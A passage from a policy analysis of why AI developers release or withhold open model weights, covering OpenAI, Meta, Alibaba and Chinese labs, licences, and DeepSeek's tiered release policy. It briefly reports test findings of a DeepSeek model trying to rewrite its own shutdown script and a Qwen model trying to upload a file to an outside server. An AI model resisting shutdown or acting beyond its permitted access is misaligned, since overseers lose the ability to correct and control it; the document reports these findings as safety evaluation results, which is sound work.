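In the first step, they assume that each adopter is immediately worth 2.5 units to the developer, and estimate the costs that best explain the openness scores. In the second, they keep those costs and estimate how much immediate and future gains each contribute. They find that an adopter is immediately worth only 0.03 units, about an eightieth of the value they assumed in the first step.

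When Jamison and Yu tried repeating both steps until the two values agreed, the calculation became unstable, so they used starting values of 1 and 5 instead. Future gains remained larger than immediate gains, but the estimated amounts changed enormously. The two are also hard to tell apart in these data, because both depend on how many adopters openness attracts. The exact split between them therefore means little, but the result is reasonable evidence that current income alone doesn't explain why these companies publish.

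The immediate gain may also differ by company. Jamison and Yu find one clearly above zero only for Qwen. This fits the idea of a complement, since Alibaba's cloud business sells access to Qwen models and help with running them. By their estimates, the gains for Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek could all be zero. DeepSeek's estimate is so uncertain that its true gain could be negative or nearly three times Qwen's.

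### A penalty they assumed

Jamison and Yu assumed from the start that openness costs more near the frontier. In their equations, the extra cost is

μ × e^(−z × gap) × openness

where the gap is the model's distance behind the frontier, μ is the cost of full openness at the frontier, and z is how quickly that cost falls as the gap widens. In a simulation, they set μ to 5,000 and z to 20. Full openness then costs 92 when the gap is 0.2, 677 when it is 0.1 and 5,000 at the frontier. Developers in the simulation therefore have a strong reason to become less open as they catch up, but only because Jamison and Yu chose those numbers.

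They warn that a near-zero μ for real models doesn't show that the penalty is absent. Their adoption estimate already makes openness less rewarding for better models, so it may account for the pattern the penalty would otherwise explain. Still, the fitted μ doesn't support the claim that followers will stop releasing weights as they approach the frontier.

The data leave out closed models, which is a more serious problem. Suppose ten followers get close to the frontier, and seven keep their best models closed because they can now charge high fees. Only the other three enter the data, and they are probably the ones that had least to lose by publishing. The data would then understate how much most of the ten stood to lose by publishing.

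A better test would include the withheld models and measure how far each model leads the best open model and trails the best closed one. If the argument is right, a developer should become less likely to publish weights as it catches up with the closed frontier, even if its lead over open models stays the same. The most useful cases would be companies that changed their release policy, because comparing a company with itself over time removes many of the differences between companies such as Alibaba and OpenAI.

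## Why did OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba keep later models closed?

OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba have each published the weights of strong models and later kept stronger ones closed. OpenAI was leading when it stopped publishing weights, which fits the argument for a permanent gap, but Meta and Alibaba were behind. The best explanation for all three is that they wanted to sell access to their best models. Safety concerns explain some of the delayed releases better than they explain the decisions to keep models closed.

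### OpenAI since GPT-2

OpenAI published the weights of its first GPT model in June 2018. When it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released a small version and held back the full one. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* reports that the company's reasons included fears of spam and of racist or otherwise offensive text. OpenAI then published larger versions in stages. It released the full weights nine months after the announcement and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

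Safety is the most believable reason OpenAI waited nine months to release the full GPT-2 model. The company had no product based on GPT-2, and if it had been planning one, it would have had little reason to give the model away.

GPT-3 followed in 2020, and OpenAI sold access to it through an API but never published its weights. When OpenAI launched the API that June, it said that the income would pay for research, that most people couldn't afford to run models of that size, and that it could cut off customers who misused a hosted model. RedMonk emphasizes money more, arguing that closing a model creates scarcity that the developer can profit from.

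GPT-3's size is a weak reason for withholding it. The large technology companies that could have run it were also the ones best placed to undercut OpenAI's service. Fear of misuse probably mattered, but with GPT-2 it had only delayed the release. By 2020 OpenAI also had something to sell, and access was worth paying for because no free model was as good. OpenAI's lead and its revenue are therefore hard to separate as reasons for keeping GPT-3 closed.

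By January 2025, free models had come much closer. Eleven days after DeepSeek published R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a Reddit Q&A that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source. He added that some colleagues disagreed and that a new policy was not the company's highest priority.

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b that August, two days before the much stronger GPT-5. Alibaba had published another open model, Qwen3-235B, eleven days before gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3-235B scores higher on Epoch AI's index (145.8 to 140.8), though the margins of error overlap. Customers who wanted a free model of roughly that strength already had one, so OpenAI gave up little income by offering another. OpenAI's closed model with the nearest score was o3-mini (141.6), a small model from January. In 2026 VentureBeat quoted an AI educator who thought a new Qwen model was just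 as good as gpt-oss-120b at a thirteenth of the size.

After Altman's remark, OpenAI released a weaker model and kept its best ones closed. The company has been more willing to defend other developers' releases. Nvidia first published its letter in favour of open weights without OpenAI's name, but according to RedMonk, OpenAI and Google both signed a day later.

### Meta closes Muse Spark

Meta published Llama 2's weights in 2023 on the day it announced the model. RedMonk counts a delay of 96 days for Llama 3.1, a year later. In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a defence of openness. Intelligibberish quotes him as calling open-source AI "the world's best shot" at using the technology to bring economic opportunity and security to everyone.

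Zuckerberg also expected Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry from 2025, according to *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*. If they had, Meta would have been a leader that released its best models, contrary to the argument for a permanent gap. But Llama never took the lead. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes Llama's reception among users and in independent rankings as middling. Meta never released the weights of Behemoth, the largest Llama model it had announced.

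By July 2025 Zuckerberg was more cautious. He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He had already said in 2024 that Meta would stop publishing if a model's abilities changed so much that releasing it seemed irresponsible.

Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, on 8 April 2026 and kept its weights closed. *Life After Llama* reports that the model led on some health tests and some that combine text with images, but did less well at coding and agentic tasks. Epoch AI scores it at 155.1, compared with 157.7 for GPT-5.4 Pro, the best closed model at the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had passed Muse Spark's score on 5 February, so Meta was about two months behind.

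Muse Spark also scored at least five points higher than any open model then available, so Meta had something customers couldn't get for free. Meta began selling access in July, according to Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model*, and presented Muse Spark as a cheaper alternative to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

*Meta Sparks A Price War* quotes Zuckerberg attacking those companies' prices for their "very high margins". If Meta had mainly wanted to reduce its rivals' margins, it could have reduced them further by giving the model away, but it chose to compete for their customers instead.

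Meta didn't need the fees to pay for training. PPC Land puts its advertising revenue at $59.36 billion in a single quarter. Meta more likely closed its models because it wanted to become a major seller of AI. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* similarly suggests that Meta kept its models proprietary to chase Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Meta reopens, one step behind its best

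Meta changed course again on 10 August 2026, when it announced Muse Glimmer, a small open model that can run on a personal computer, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, reports that Zuckerberg justified openness by warning against a few companies or governments controlling advanced AI. Zuckerberg also argued that the United States could not lead if it restricted distillation.

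Commercial explanations fit the timing at least as well. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* points to pressure from fast-improving Chinese open models. Constellation Research thinks Meta was responding to businesses that wanted control over their models as the cost of using AI rose. In April, when Muse Spark came out, Zuckerberg promised that some Muse models would be open, so Meta may always have intended to release some of them.

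Meta kept its promise about two months later, releasing Muse Spark Open on 14 October (gen-ai.news, *Welcome Muse Spark Open*, 2026). Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks it is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, which would have lowered its score on the evaluator Artificial Analysis's index by only about one point. Meta had already released version 1.3 by then. Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open as easily the strongest American open model, but behind two Chinese ones, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

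Only days earlier, Meta had launched two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and kept both closed.

Safety can explain some of the wait, since Meta used the time to make the model harder to misuse without a host's filters. It may also have influenced the decision in April. But Meta was willing to publish a model from the same family six months later, when it had better models to sell and other companies' open models were stronger. Publishing costs the least revenue under those conditions.

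The licence also protects Meta's revenue. Lambert notes that a company whose total revenue exceeds $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta. Products that use Muse Spark Open must display "Built with Muse", and users must accept rules on how they use it. These terms also cover derived models and the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether other developers may safely train on those outputs. Meta does allow internal use and research.

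### Alibaba publishes one Max model

Alibaba has long published many small and medium-sized Qwen models, often under permissive licences, but has usually sold its largest ones, called Max, only as a service. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026), the company says it has released more than 460 Qwen models, with over three billion downloads.

Alibaba's closed Max models weren't at the frontier. Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, scores 144.9 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as Alibaba's own open Qwen3-235B. GPT-5, released a month earlier, scores 150. On 20 April 2026 Alibaba released a closed preview of Qwen 3.6 Max, which scores 150.2, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6. So customers could download a rival's model that was at least roughly as good as the one Alibaba was selling.

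This fits poorly with the idea that companies withhold models because those models are better than the free ones. Alibaba may have been selling convenience more than capability. A company that already keeps its data on Alibaba's cloud might pay for a hosted Qwen model there even if it could run Kimi K2.6 more cheaply elsewhere. Alibaba would lose some of these customers if other clouds could host the same Qwen model.

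In August 2026 Alibaba released the weights of a Max model, Qwen3.8-Max, for the first time. It had kept the previous version, Qwen3.7-Max, closed. The new model has 2.4 trillion parameters. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* ranks it fifth overall on the Artificial Analysis index and second among open models.

Alibaba still reserved some features for its paying customers. According to Qwen's description, the downloadable version handles only text, and users can't switch off its reasoning. The hosted version accepts images, has built-in tools and can work with a million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) by default, compared with about 262,000 for the download.

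The licence also requires companies with revenue above $50 million over twelve months to get a separate agreement if they host the model for others or sell a general assistant for work, eWeek reports. Companies may use it internally without one. The small Qwen3.8-27B has the much looser Apache 2.0 licence, and eWeek sees that model as a way to attract customers who will later pay for Max.

Alibaba later set stricter terms for a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Its licence requires companies in the hosting or work-assistant business to get permission for any commercial use, however little they earn. Forkast reports that Alibaba, following Moonshot's example, has also been negotiating for a share of the revenue other companies make from its open weights.

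### Qwen4-Max stays closed

On 16 November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, again without releasing its flagship's weights. PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, notes that Alibaba promised open versions of smaller Qwen4 models but did not mention releasing Max's weights.

Qwen4-Max was competitive but not a clear leader. It came first on four of the 16 benchmarks Alibaba reported, and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 beat it on the other 12. Its position varied widely even among coding tests. It scored 75.7 on DeepSWE, ahead of Opus 5.5 at 74.2, but 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, far behind Kimi K3.1 at 67.2 (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

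Alibaba has begun to keep its promise about the smaller models. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported on 4 December that the company had published a 35-billion-parameter model, about a seventieth the size of Qwen4-Max, under Apache 2.0. RedMonk found that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after a launch. That period had already passed for Qwen4-Max, though Alibaba could still publish it later.

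Alibaba most likely kept Qwen4-Max closed to increase revenue. AI Central reports that the company wants to reach $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years. Alibaba had already stopped publishing its newest models in other areas. It released the weights of versions 2.1 and 2.2 of its video model, WAN, but offered versions 2.5 to 2.7 only as paid services. Those closures make it less likely that closing Qwen4-Max was a one-off decision.

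### Could cost or safety explain the closures?

High training costs add to the pressure for revenue, especially if a company must soon pay for another training run, but they are not by themselves a reason to keep a model closed. RedMonk quotes Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, as saying in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." But closing a model helps a company recover its training costs only if the model earns more than it would if it were open.

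Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max but withheld those of Qwen4-Max three months later. Both models have a main network of 2.4 trillion parameters, but the newer one uses 71 billion of them for each token, compared with 95 billion for the older one, so it should be cheaper to run. Alibaba says the average cost of a task on its internal work test fell from $4.43 to $1.67. Running costs are therefore unlikely to be why Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max, though training costs could have risen.

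Safety doesn't easily explain it either. According to Stan, Alibaba removed training data meant to improve Qwen4-Max's ability to attack computer systems and added training to reduce the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. All else equal, those steps would make the weights safer to publish. But a more capable model could still be more dangerous after such training, and critics had been examining Alibaba's open models more closely. In October, the AI company Cohere said Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test.

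The model's size and Alibaba's rank changed little between August and November. Alibaba was trying to earn more from its weights then, and withholding them does that more reliably than negotiating with every host. The timing suggests that this was the motive, but a private decision about safety would look the same from outside.

| Decision | Position at the time | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
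| OpenAI delays GPT-2 | Leading | Safety |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-3 | Leading | Revenue, made possible by its lead |
| Meta withholds Muse Spark | About two months behind | Desire to sell access, with safety as a possible second reason |
| Alibaba withholds Qwen4-Max | First on a quarter of its chosen tests | Cloud revenue |

### Four ways of holding back

These companies have retreated from openness in different ways, with different effects on the open frontier. They have withheld some models' weights entirely, including those of GPT-3 and, so far, Muse Wonder and Qwen4-Max. A company can also publish a smaller or weaker model, delay the release, or attach a restrictive licence. Meta did all three with Muse Spark Open, which is weaker than its best model and was released after a delay under tight terms.

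A weaker version and a delay both add to the lag. Suppose a follower's best model is b months behind the closed frontier at launch. The follower publishes a version that scores g points lower, d months later. If the closed frontier rises by r points a month, the published model's lag at release is

L = b + d + g/r

If a follower is two months behind the leader, waits four months and then releases a model 3.5 points weaker than its best, the released model will be nine months behind. The weaker version accounts for three of those months, at Epoch AI's recent rate of 14 points a year. If the follower released its best model at once, the lag would be only two months.

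At that rate, the nine-point difference between gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 is about eight months of progress. A company can therefore announce an open model on almost the same day as its flagship and still withhold as much capability as if it had delayed the flagship's weights by eight months.

Delays in publishing weights seem to be getting longer, at least in the United States, though not steadily. RedMonk found that American developers often take a hundred days or more to publish weights, if they publish them at all. It thinks early delays were mostly for safety reviews, while recent ones are more often commercial. But OpenAI delayed GPT-2's weights for nine months, longer than Meta delayed those of either Llama 3.1 or Muse Spark Open.

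A restrictive licence doesn't lengthen the lag, because anyone can still download the weights on the day of release. It mainly affects how much other companies can earn from the model. Lambert expects many users to ignore Meta's terms and thinks Meta will probably pursue only serious violations. But a licence that brings in fees from large hosts gives a developer less reason to close its next model.

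### Do followers still publish their best models?

Meta's recent decisions count against the claim that trailing developers gain by publishing their best models. Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark and, six months later, those of the stronger Muse Wonder models, even though it still trailed the leaders. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis scored Muse Wonder at 44 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65.

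The 21-point difference probably overstates how far behind Meta was when it made the decision. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about four weeks after Muse Wonder, and the score of 44 does not cover Muse Wonder Full. In October, Lambert judged that on traditional benchmarks the two Muse models were behind only Opus 5.5 and similar to the best from OpenAI and Google. Meta may have been close enough to charge for access, like the follower in the invented profit table, which could charge before it caught up with the leader.

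The size of Meta's lead over open models fits its decisions in 2026 better than its rank among AI developers does. Meta withheld Muse Spark when it was well ahead of the best open model, then published a version of it after Chinese open models had overtaken it. But the lead doesn't explain why Meta published Llama 3.1 in 2024, when it was the best open model. Meta said then that selling access to models was not its business. Two years later it was selling access, so it had more to lose by publishing.

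Alibaba's decisions are harder to explain with a simple rule. It withheld Max models when free ones were about as good, published Qwen3.8-Max when it was second among open models, and then withheld Qwen4-Max. Its cloud business gives it a reason to publish small models to attract customers and keep the largest for those who pay. A company's ability to sell access on a large scale seems to predict its decisions better than whether it is leading.

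The argument for a permanent gap can hold without Meta's and Alibaba's best models, because only one capable follower has to keep publishing. But the followers most likely to do so are now companies with fewer other products to sell, such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. Even they may not publish everything, since DeepSeek has set safety conditions for releasing its most capable weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

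## Will Chinese developers go on publishing weights?

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax will probably keep publishing the weights of strong models while they trail the American leaders, though some releases may come later or on stricter terms. They are most likely to withhold a model that catches up with the leaders. DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December 2026 that requires more checks before release the closer a model gets to the best closed models, and the company says this is for safety. The Chinese government could stop all four companies at once, but so far it has let their strongest releases go ahead.

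### Four companies in December 2026

DeepSeek calls itself a research team "adhering to an open-source approach" in a guide to how its models work. It publishes weights mainly under the permissive MIT licence, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). It may also be able to put off making money. Yicai, the business news outlet that ran 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026), reported in November that DeepSeek seemed to have raised about 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) from 31 investors. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept control, so he has a lot of say over how long investors wait for a return.

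Moonshot depends more directly on selling its models. Its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million by March, before Kimi K3 attracted more customers than the company could serve. By November, Moonshot had a successor model, Kimi K3.1.

Z.ai and MiniMax have been listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026, so they publish accounts and answer to shareholders. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is one of the two strongest Chinese open models, along with Kimi K3. MiniMax launched a new flagship model, M4, in early December. TechNode reports that M4 can process a million tokens at a time and supports Chinese-made chips.

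MiniMax has promised to keep releasing weights. The promise is some evidence that it will, because breaking it would annoy the programmers who build on its models. But a general promise is easy to make, and a company can keep it by publishing smaller models, as Alibaba has done since it withheld Qwen4-Max. Moonshot's promise in July was more informative because it covered a particular flagship, and anyone could check within two weeks that the company had kept it.

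### Are the licences getting stricter?

Chinese models are popular but don't yet earn much. On 30 November, Yicai put their weekly use at nine times that of foreign models. A week earlier, it said their developers still had to work out how to make money.

Moonshot and Alibaba have responded with licences that require large hosts to reach a separate agreement, but DeepSeek still mostly uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone sell access to a model without paying.

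A strict licence could still be a step towards withholding weights. Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max under a strict licence in August, then kept Qwen4-Max closed in November. Moonshot might also keep a model closed if its talks with American cloud companies fail. Or it might decide that the attention from publishing is worth more than the fees, since it has fewer other products to sell than Alibaba.

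DeepSeek may tighten its terms for a different reason. According to a report by the technology site Zhidx (程, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*), its new policy calls for licences and acceptable-use terms that cover the harms it is worried about. The MIT licence doesn't restrict use, so DeepSeek would need a different licence or a separate set of terms. New terms would give it grounds to act against a company that broke them, but would do little to stop a criminal who already had the weights.

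### DeepSeek's four risk areas

DeepSeek used to say very little in public about dangerous capabilities. In September 2025, Digitimes relayed a South China Morning Post report that the company had quietly evaluated its systems for frontier risks, without disclosing when or what it tested. The document of 3 December is a 12-page summary of an internal policy, and it covers four areas:

- **Cyberattacks:** whether a model could carry out attacks on a large scale.
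- **Chemical and biological risks:** whether it would make such weapons easier to design, obtain or use.
- **Harmful manipulation:** whether it could persuade or deceive large numbers of people, or a few people who make important decisions.
- **Loss of control:** whether people could become unable to steer, change or shut down the model. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, a report for the Beijing News, lists self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to new goals among the behaviours this covers.

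In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It distinguishes a model that can deceive people but isn't inclined to from one that does deceive them. That distinction is less reassuring for open weights, because someone who downloads a model can train it to behave differently.

DeepSeek approves hosted access and downloadable weights separately, so it could sell access to a model whose weights it won't publish. Before publishing weights, it tests the model without the filters that protect its hosted service.

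At DeepSeek's request, Concordia AI tested an August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the results, published on 25 November, show how much the filters can matter. ChinaTechNews reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. Testing only the hosted service would have understated the downloadable model's rate by more than two-thirds.

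### Three tiers, set by comparison with rivals

DeepSeek then compares the model's ability in each area (M) with that of the strongest open-weight model (O) and the leading closed models (F). It uses the result to place the model in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | M < O | The standard safety assessment |
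| L2 | O ≤ M < F | A red-line analysis, strict mitigation, tests without hosted filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | M ≥ F | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval by the committee |

At L2, DeepSeek must prioritize mitigations that keep working after a release, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. It must also consider releasing the model in stages.

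Kimi K3 shows how the tiers would work. In the British and American government tests, it got further through a simulated network attack than GLM-5.2 but not as far as the strongest American models. If DeepSeek had built Kimi K3 and relied on this test, the model would have been L2 for cyberattacks.

DeepSeek rates the four areas separately and ignores a model's overall ranking. A model that trails the leaders in most respects would face the strictest conditions if it matched them in biology. A model could also be the best open one at mathematics and office work and still be L1 in all four areas, if DeepSeek had kept its dangerous skills weak. This gives DeepSeek a reason to remove those skills, but removing hacking skills without making the model worse at ordinary programming would be hard.

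A red line marks a level of risk that DeepSeek won't accept. The analysis draws on a framework from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the news site Guancha (观察者网). The framework sets five red lines across the four areas and considers where someone would use the model, who might do harm with it and what it would enable them to do.

DeepSeek also estimates how likely and severe each harm is, how uncertain those estimates are, and how much the release would add to existing risks. If the remaining risk is too high, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

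### Why a safety rule depends on rank

The economic argument is that followers stop publishing weights when they catch up because publishing would then lose them too much revenue. DeepSeek's policy could also lead it to stop at that point, even if the company didn't care about revenue.

The tiers make sense if releases are judged by how much danger they add. A model that is worse at hacking than one people can already download gives attackers little they didn't have, while one that matches the closed frontier gives them abilities that only closed models had offered. The same model can therefore be risky to publish one month and fairly harmless to publish six months later.

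Any release that surpasses existing open models in a dangerous capability must be L2 or L3, because an L1 model is by definition weaker in that capability than one already available. So DeepSeek's committee will have to approve most of the releases that matter for closed-model safeguards. L3 will affect DeepSeek less often as long as its models stay well behind the leaders, as V4 Pro was in April.

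The policy should slightly strengthen the first half of the permanent-gap argument, that open models stay behind. If DeepSeek caught up with the closed frontier in one of these areas, it would need a documented safety margin before it could publish. The policy affects the second half, that open models stay close, mostly by delaying releases. If a model is five months behind the leaders when DeepSeek finishes it and the review takes another month, it will be six months behind at release.

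Comparing models with their rivals also has a weakness, because another company's release can exempt a model that is over the red line from red-line analysis. Suppose dangerous ability is scored from 0 to 100 and the red line is at 70. The best open model scores 60, the best closed one scores 90, and a new DeepSeek model scores 73. The new model is L2, fails the red-line analysis and stays closed. If another company then publishes a model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model becomes L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis, even though it hasn't changed.

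The least cautious developer can therefore lower the standard for DeepSeek. DeepSeek could still refuse to publish, because it also considers the cumulative risk of many releases, and an L1 model still has to pass a safety assessment. But the requirement most likely to stop the release would no longer apply.

If Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax adopted the same policy, none of them would be first to publish a model that crossed the red line. Z.ai is familiar with the idea, having worked with Concordia AI on a risk framework for open weights. But any company willing to go first would still undo the others' restraint.

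DeepSeek compares its models with closed models that customers can use through an API, but the leading developers don't always release their best models. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept their strongest models for internal use, F would stay low, and a DeepSeek model could reach L3 while still far behind the true frontier. Open models would then fall further behind partly because the leaders had become more cautious.

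### How much is left to judgement?

DeepSeek has a lot of freedom in applying the policy. ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgement, sets no fixed numerical limits and doesn't commit to publishing its full analysis of a top-tier model's safety margin. Outsiders might learn that DeepSeek found the margin sufficient but not how large it was.

The choice of test could decide a model's tier. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding software vulnerabilities but far below it at exploiting them. A DeepSeek model with those scores would be L3 for cyberattacks if tested on finding vulnerabilities and L2 if tested on exploiting them. DeepSeek would also have to decide how to treat the margin of error. If it counted two models as equal unless the closed one was clearly better, as Epoch AI did in its headline estimate, more models would be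 in L3.

An internal committee makes the decision. Its members, of whom there are at least seven, including a chair and two vice-chairs, come from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. They can invite outside experts but don't have to. DeepSeek requires the teams that test a model for safety to be independent of those that manage its release. That should make it harder to hide a bad result, but some of the people who weigh the result will still want the product to succeed. 刘 doubts that voluntary promises of this kind will hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

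A committee under commercial pressure might approve a risky release to win users, or it might decide that the safety margin is too small to release a model that would earn more if it stayed closed. In either case, DeepSeek could truthfully say that it had followed the policy.

One safeguard against this is the model card, the document DeepSeek publishes with every general-purpose model. In the card, DeepSeek will now have to state that it completed the assessment, summarise the results (including those of outside evaluators) and give its reasons for the release. Outside testers could then compare the summary with their own measurements.

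The published version of the policy may not be final. By 4 December, 观察者网 had noticed that the document was gone from DeepSeek's website, though copies were circulating on social media. DeepSeek may have wanted to correct it, or the authorities may have objected. Experts cited by Digitimes in 2025 thought Chinese companies were discreet about AI risks because officials were wary of those risks. That makes official pressure plausible but doesn't show that it occurred. Removing a summary from the website doesn't cancel the internal policy. The next model card will be better evidence of whether DeepSeek is applying it.

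### Beijing's two aims

On 17 July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a call to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that some people read too much into this line by taking it as a promise that open releases would continue whatever the risks.

Xi presented four views on AI development. The first was about openness and shared benefits, but the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". He ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Mandarin generally uses the same word for "security" and "safety", and "control" can mean the state's control over technology or people's control over an AI system.

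Neither aim is new. Webster traces the phrase "open source and openness" to the government's 2017 AI plan. That plan predates today's language models, so the phrase originally meant something broader than publishing weights. The 2023 rules on generative AI give equal emphasis to development and security. Webster concludes that the government wants both and hasn't decided what to do when they conflict.

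Open releases have served the Chinese government well so far. Software all over the world now uses Chinese models, which may improve opinions of China and bring customers to its cloud companies. Cheap open models also put pressure on American developers' prices while the United States is restricting China's access to chips. Open releases can also help Chinese chipmakers. Yicai reported on 2 December that an open release by DeepSeek, which included results from Chinese computing hardware, had sent 14 stocks linked to Huawei's Ascend chips up by the daily limit.

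### The case that Beijing will restrict releases

The Chinese government can stop companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means. Webster thinks cyber risk could persuade it to do so. Anyone can download a Chinese model, including people who want to attack Chinese companies and ministries. In July, the British and American governments judged the top Chinese models to be well behind the best American ones in offensive cyber skills. That may be one reason Beijing hasn't acted, but it will weaken as Chinese models improve.

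China's position in the race may also matter. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue that the balance between growth and control shifts in cycles, depending on how the leadership sees the country's technological and economic position. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), which published the paper, says the science ministry led AI policy during the growth-led phase after 2017, while the internet regulator played only a marginal part.

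If countries tend to favour growth when they feel behind and control when they feel confident, China would be more likely to restrict the release of weights once it caught up with the United States. Releases would also give American rivals knowledge they didn't already have, so the government would have more to lose by allowing them. Its incentives would then change with China's position in the race, much as a company's do.

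Restrictions would also be easier to introduce now than a year ago, because officials could adapt DeepSeek's tiers and make them compulsory instead of designing a new system. Alibaba and Tencent have already announced that they will reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, 观察者网 reports. The government might decide that such voluntary steps make rules unnecessary, or it could require every developer to take them.

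### The case that it won't

People have predicted a crackdown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but it hasn't come. As Webster points out, officials could have blocked DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 and evidently didn't consider them an unacceptable risk. This is good evidence of how officials will treat models of that strength, but weaker evidence of how they will treat stronger ones.

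Webster also doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a ban. An opponent of the Communist Party could in theory run an uncensored model on private hardware, but running the best models at full capacity can require millions of dollars' worth of equipment. The developers have also trained their models to observe some political limits. And anyone who used a model to reach many people would still have to do so on platforms that check users' identities and monitor their posts.

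A ban would also give China only partial protection, because copies of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 would remain in circulation and attackers could use American open models such as Muse Spark Open. China would lose the influence and goodwill that its releases bring.

Short of a ban, the government could also ask for a safety review, a delay between hosted access and the release of weights, or the removal of particular skills from the model. These steps would address the cyber risk while keeping most of the benefits, so they seem more likely than a ban. That could change quickly if a Chinese open model were used in a serious attack on Chinese organisations, or if a Chinese model took the overall lead.

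A ban would weaken the permanent-gap argument more than any one company's decision, because it would apply to all four developers at once. The best open models would remain available, but no better ones would appear until a developer outside China published one. Meta is the obvious candidate, but it keeps its strongest models closed, so the lag would probably grow.

### How to recognise a commercial decision

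If one of these companies closes its next flagship, it may cite safety whatever its real reason is. The date of a release is also weak evidence of motive. When a rival publishes a stronger model, a DeepSeek model may drop to a lower tier, and the company also loses less revenue by publishing it. Concern for either safety or revenue would therefore lead DeepSeek to publish soon after a rival does.

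A withheld model's capabilities are better evidence of the developer's motive. Suppose DeepSeek sells access to a model that is excellent at office work but keeps the weights. If outside testers find that the model is weaker than the best open one in all four risk areas, DeepSeek's own policy would put it in L1, and safety would be a poor explanation for withholding it. If the model matches the best closed models in hacking, safety is a believable reason, though the company may also want the revenue.

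A government order would probably affect several companies within a few weeks, including those with little revenue to protect, and would stop releases under both paid and free licences. Companies that stop for commercial reasons should do so at more varied times, starting with those that have most to gain from selling access. If Moonshot stopped publishing after a year of rapid growth while MiniMax continued, revenue would be a better explanation than a government order.

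The financial accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax could help to date such a change. A company whose income from hosted access is growing fast has more to lose by publishing its weights, and its managers may say so more openly to shareholders than to programmers. If a company stopped publishing its weights soon after it started using a large supply of Chinese-made chips, with no new rule or safety finding in between, it would most likely have decided that it no longer needed other companies to host its models.

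## What keeps followers close, and what could leave them behind?

Followers stay close to the leaders partly by learning from them and partly through their own research. The lag could grow by several months if the leaders sped up or if followers had access to fewer chips. If strong releases stop, the most likely cause is a single decision that affects every Chinese developer at once. The best open models still available would then be American, and those are weaker.

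### Competing with a tenth of the computing power

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai put together, according to Epoch AI. A company with less computing power is limited to fewer experiments, smaller models and fewer users. To keep up, followers have to get more out of each chip than the leaders do.

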